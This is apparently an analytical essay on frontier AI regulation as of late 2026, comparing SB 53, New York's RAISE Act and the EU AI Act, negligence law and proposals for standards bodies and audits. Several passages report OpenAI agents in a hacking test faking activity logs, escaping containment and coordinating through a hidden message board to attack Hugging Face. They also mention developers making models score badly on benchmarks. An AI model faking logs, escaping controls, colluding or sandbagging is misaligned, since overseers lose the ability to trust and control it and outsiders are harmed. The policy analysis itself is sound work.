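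| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue over $500 million | Much the same companies | Providers of models above 10^25 operations on the EU market, whatever their revenue |
| What they must produce | A public framework, a public report with each model, and regular summaries for the state on internal use | A public framework and public reports | A framework and model reports for the Commission, with public summaries where needed |
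| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 | In force; the Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026 |

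The penalties differ greatly in size. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. If its revenue stayed at that level for a year, the largest European fine would be about $2 billion.

Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but the state laws may not last. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft in Congress would override state rules on model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December.

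### The first test of SB 53

The Hugging Face breach was the first serious test of California's law, but an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2026).

SB 53 lists four kinds of reportable incident. Three involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like this kind of deception. The law makes an exception for tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so the exception may not apply. The strongest defense of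 the state's conclusion is that the faked logs did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

The European code would probably have been harder to avoid, because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category with a five-day deadline. OpenAI could still argue that a model in an internal test was not yet on the European market.

California's attorney general is investigating the breach. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state will have trouble punishing violations if it can't tell whether companies are complying.

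The law does more for employees who raise an alarm. Staff who handle the most serious risks may report a danger to the state's attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal channel, tell them every month what it has done about their report, and share the reports with its directors every quarter. These rules would make it harder for an executive to ignore a warning quietly. But employees in other jobs get less protection, and the law gives nobody the power to delay a test.

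### Do penalties make companies promise less?

Punishing companies for broken promises gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones, and it puts the legal risk on the more careful company. A company that promises 30 days of outside testing and allows 20 has broken California's law, while one that promises "appropriate" testing and allows 5 has probably not.

Anthropic's behaviour supports this objection, since the document it used to comply with the law is much thinner than its main safety policy. The small fine makes the problem worse. A $1 million penalty won't persuade a company to delay a launch worth hundreds of millions, but a state lawsuit is embarrassing enough to make lawyers cautious about wording. The public could end up with vague promises in place of precise ones, and with little enforcement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) acknowledged in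 its analysis that the bill prescribed no particular standards for what companies disclose, and noted that the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million.

Several features of the laws limit the damage. A company must address all ten of California's topics, so a developer with no policy on internal use has to write one. A company can still weaken a promise, but if it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

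The ban on false statements applies beyond the framework to any materially misleading claim about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, including claims in blog posts and voluntary policies. A company therefore can't file a thin document with the state and claim elsewhere to have safeguards it lacks. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so it doesn't stop a company from later dropping a promise that was sincere when made.

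New York addresses vagueness more directly than California. Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The new office could use its rulemaking power to specify how much detail is enough. In Europe, the Commission can find a framework inadequate, so a developer that promises little risks failing to comply.

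The objection therefore applies most strongly to the most precise promises of the most careful companies. Elsewhere, the laws probably raise the standard, because five leading developers published or updated fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached. Legislators could keep both gains by setting a few specific duties themselves, such as a minimum period of outside testing, and requiring companies to explain the rest.

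### When industry custom is no defence

Courts can also raise a minimum standard without any new statute. In a negligence case, what other developers usually do is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive.

The leading case concerns two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, which were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed the twice-daily forecasts that led other tugs to take shelter. The owner argued that most tug companies did not supply radios. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand rejected this defence, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap and available device and that courts "must in the end say what is required".

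Hand later put the test as a formula, B < P × L. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost (B) is less than the harm it would be expected to prevent, which is the chance of the accident (P) times the loss (L). Suppose live monitoring of AI agents costs a developer $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million break-in from 10% to 2%. Monitoring then prevents $4 million of expected harm a year (8% of $50 million), so a developer that goes without it is negligent even if no rival has it. If monitoring cost $6 million a year, the developer would not be negligent. Courts rarely have figures this exact, and juries weigh the same considerations more loosely.

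Following custom protects a defendant best when the people at risk had some say in the custom. If business customers have long accepted a certain rate of errors at a certain price, a judge has reason to think the practice is a sensible compromise. Custom also helps the defendant when the missing precaution was expensive or unproven. Most American states go further for doctors and treat the profession's customary practice as the legal standard.

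Industry custom protects a defendant least when the victims were strangers, who had no chance to bargain, and the precaution was cheap and well known. It is also little help where no settled custom exists, as in much of AI safety. And it can count against a company, because taking fewer precautions than rivals normally do is evidence of carelessness.

In January 2026 Ashley St. Clair, a writer, sued xAI over sexualised images of her that people had made with Grok. If competing image generators usually refuse such requests, that industry custom would help the plaintiff in a case like this, because xAI would have to explain why it omitted a safeguard that its rivals found practical.

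Families of victims of a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have sued OpenAI. The company had banned the attacker's account months earlier but had not told the police, because it saw no imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. A court would first have to decide whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty, since the law often doesn't require a company to protect strangers from someone else's crime. If OpenAI did owe them a duty, it could point to other companies that use a similar test for calling the police, and the families could cite *The T.J. Hooper* to argue that all of these companies set the threshold too high.

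A claim over the Hugging Face breach would most closely resemble the tugboat case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all used the same testing contractor, so OpenAI could say that it followed common practice. But Hugging Face had no part in the test, and properly cutting the test machines off from the internet, or watching the agents as they worked, might have been a small burden compared with the risk. OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on earlier escapes, which makes it hard to argue that this one was unforeseeable.

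The new state laws don't give victims a right to sue. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) expressly rules this out, and only California's attorney general can seek the penalty under SB 53. But SB 53 leaves people's existing rights in place, and the documents it makes companies publish are useful evidence. Courts usually let a jury hear that a company broke its own safety rules, although this doesn't prove negligence by itself. The legislatures of both states also found that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", in the words of the New York State Senate. This finding creates no duty, but plaintiffs will probably quote it because "due care" is a term from negligence law.

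American federal courts, and most state courts, don't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident to prove earlier carelessness, so a developer need not fear that improving its safeguards will make it lose the case. But the improvement changes the industry custom against which courts will judge the next accident, including one at a rival. The internal standards that the Accord's signatories are due to produce in January could have the same effect.

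Lawsuits are slow, however. The *T.J. Hooper* decision came four years after the storm, and several generations of AI models would appear in that time. A court also rules on one accident and can't tell developers in advance how to test the next model.

### Proposals for a standards body

An expert body could set standards faster than courts or legislatures. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), by Google DeepMind head Hassabis, is the most detailed proposal. It calls for the United States to set up an organisation modelled on FINRA, with federal oversight. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and the industry would provide most of the funding.

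Membership would depend on what a company's models can do. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class, regardless of where it was developed or whether its weights were open. This is better than counting computing operations, because a developer that found a way to train a dangerous model with fewer operations would still be covered. But a developer would learn only after training that the rules applied to it, and it could try to make its model score badly.

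Developers would at first submit their models to the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, attempts to get around safeguards, and signs of deception. It would update the tests about every three months and eventually write its own secret ones, so that companies could not train their models to pass. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. In a serious situation, the body could also coordinate a slowdown, because companies that agreed to one among themselves would risk violating antitrust law.

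Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) found that Amodei and Altman broadly agreed with Hassabis on outside testing and on a body that could limit access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed with other chief executives, including Zuckerberg, who reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more, according to Li Jia's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (2026), a Chinese account of the original report in The Information.

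Their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be weaker than the body Hassabis described. Besides its work on testing, incident reports and auditors, it would spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. This could be its most useful task, because it would give an agreed meaning to phrases that each company now interprets for itself. The working group has not decided whether the authority will test models or how membership will work. Li Jia reports that Meta and many open-source developers will probably be outside the first round of evaluations.

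Without a law requiring membership, a reluctant company could refuse to join, and the founders would again have to choose between a low standard for everyone and a higher one for only the companies willing to accept it.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the results it wants and licenses several private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. Each developer must hire one of these verifiers. The verifiers compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that lets dangerous models through. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have encouraged developers to take part by letting them use a verifier's certificate as a defence in some lawsuits, but it did not pass.

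The federal government also tests models itself, mainly through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has pushed developers to submit models a month before release, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. Axios reports that fears about hacking led officials to improvise regulation twice in the summer of 2026, first for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then for OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

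| | Hassabis's proposal | The three companies' authority | Licensed private verifiers | Federal testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Any developer above a capability threshold | Undecided; three founders | Any developer the law names | Developers that submit their models |
| Testing before release | Up to 30 days, later compulsory | Supports it; may not do it | By the verifier the developer hires | About a month |
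| Who pays | Mostly the industry | Not announced, presumably its members | The developer | Taxpayers |
| Sanction | No access to the US market, once compulsory | None announced | Loss of the certificate | Informal pressure |
| Who might capture it | Large funders | Founding members | Clients looking for a lenient verifier | The administration of the day |

Capture means that a body comes to serve the companies it is supposed to check, which can happen without bribery. A standards body needs people who understand frontier models, and most of them work, have worked or hope to work for frontier developers. Its members also fund it and know more about their own systems than its staff do. The body may then set tests that its members already pass, or that outsiders struggle to pass. According to Li Jia, some people in the industry told The Information that the authority could become a barrier for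 open-source competitors.

This problem is more obvious with private verifiers, since a developer can replace one it finds too strict. Licensing helps only if the government notices lenient verifiers and acts before an accident exposes them. Federal testers don't depend on developers' fees, and they can use secret knowledge about weapons that no private body would have. But a new administration can quickly change the testing priorities, and after the Pentagon dispute a developer might doubt that officials would always favour more caution.

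The body Hassabis proposes is probably the best of the four if Congress lets it keep models off the market, and only a modest improvement on the Frontier Model Forum otherwise. Even with that power, the design has two gaps. ITPro doubts that foreign developers would submit to American approval except to gain access to the American market, and China has called for a global organisation open to every country. A test before release would also come too late to prevent harm that a model does inside the company, as an OpenAI model did in July.

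### What makes an external audit informative

All of these designs rely on outsiders checking a company, and some checks are much more informative than others. An audit is informative if careless companies are much more likely to fail it than careful ones. Suppose 70% of developers are careful. A lenient auditor passes all of these and 90% of the careless ones. A company that passes is then 72% likely to be careful, so the public learns almost nothing from the audit. If a stricter auditor passes 95% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones, a company that passes is 88% likely to be careful.

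Auditors first need access, because they can't fail a company for something they never saw. In an August report on the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research established that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had found a hidden message board and that 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI let them examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, Mission Local reports. Their report is therefore informative about the agents but a poor guide to whether OpenAI had been careful.

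Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they audit. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits by Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. AI developers could copy this by paying into a common fund and letting a standards body assign the auditors. The gain might be smaller, because judging a safety team is much harder than measuring a chimney's emissions.

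Outsiders also need to read the findings. A full audit may contain details that would help a hacker, but the auditor could publish what it examined, what it was not allowed to examine, and whether the company passed. The limits on what it could examine are easy to overlook, but readers can't properly judge a clean report on 18 chosen days unless they know the days were chosen.

Finally, someone has to be able to make companies fix the problems auditors find. METR's October 2026 review of how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents drew on deep access and found important gaps, but METR could only recommend changes. Auditors don't need this power if their reports go to a body that has it, as the nuclear institute's reports could go to a regulator. The Accord sends its audits to a committee of the company's own board, which can order fixes but may be unwilling to.

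California lawmakers want to go much further and station independent safety auditors inside the leading developers, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). The US nuclear regulator has kept its own inspectors at every plant for decades. A permanent auditor could see how a company behaves on ordinary days, not just on dates the company chooses. Auditors who share an office with the staff for years may start to think like them, so nuclear inspectors have to move on after several years. The state's attorney general and a state senator have also introduced a bill for AI "speed limits" (CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026)).

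### The case against binding rules

Opponents of binding rules argue first that nobody yet knows which rules would work. A law written too early could force companies to keep doing something useless, and legislatures are slow to correct mistakes. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar point in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and shutdown mechanisms and made developers liable for catastrophes. According to Lawfare, he objected that the bill was too blanket a restriction and out of step with the pace of the technology.

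SB 53 applies to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, a rule that could age badly. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a fixed threshold will miss new models that are just as capable but need less computing power to train, while still catching old, inefficient ones. To address this, the law requires a state department to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature still has to adopt them. New York lets an agency write rules itself, which is faster but gives companies an agency to lobby.

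In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call the choice of when to regulate an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They favour laws like SB 53 because these make companies produce the evidence needed for better rules. Two people who worked on the study have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which illustrates how small the pool of experts is but is no reason to dismiss the study.

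Waiting also has drawbacks. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by about two years. Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach, though he was running for Congress on his record and had a strong incentive to say so. His claim is plausible for reporting, since the earlier bill's duties could be triggered in more ways. We can only guess whether a yearly audit would have found the weakness in time.

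The second argument concerns cost. If compliance took ten staff at $500,000 each, the $5 million would be 1% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and less than 0.01% for Anthropic at its current revenue rate. Paperwork on that scale won't hold back the leaders. A compulsory 30-day wait before each release would set them back far more, though less than a voluntary one, because a company loses little ground when all its rivals wait too. Foreign developers that stay out of the American market, however, wouldn't have to wait.

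Binding rules can also block better ones. SB 53 prevents Californian cities and counties from regulating catastrophic AI risk, and the draft in Congress would do the same to states. This is a good argument against a weak national rule that forbids stricter ones, but not against a law that sets a minimum and lets other governments exceed it.

The Reason Foundation's other worry, that reporting will become a formality, is harder to answer. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The summaries are useful only if officials can understand them and follow up. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish a yearly report on the safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. The state reads the law as not requiring OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, so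 the first yearly report could leave out the best-known AI incident of the year.
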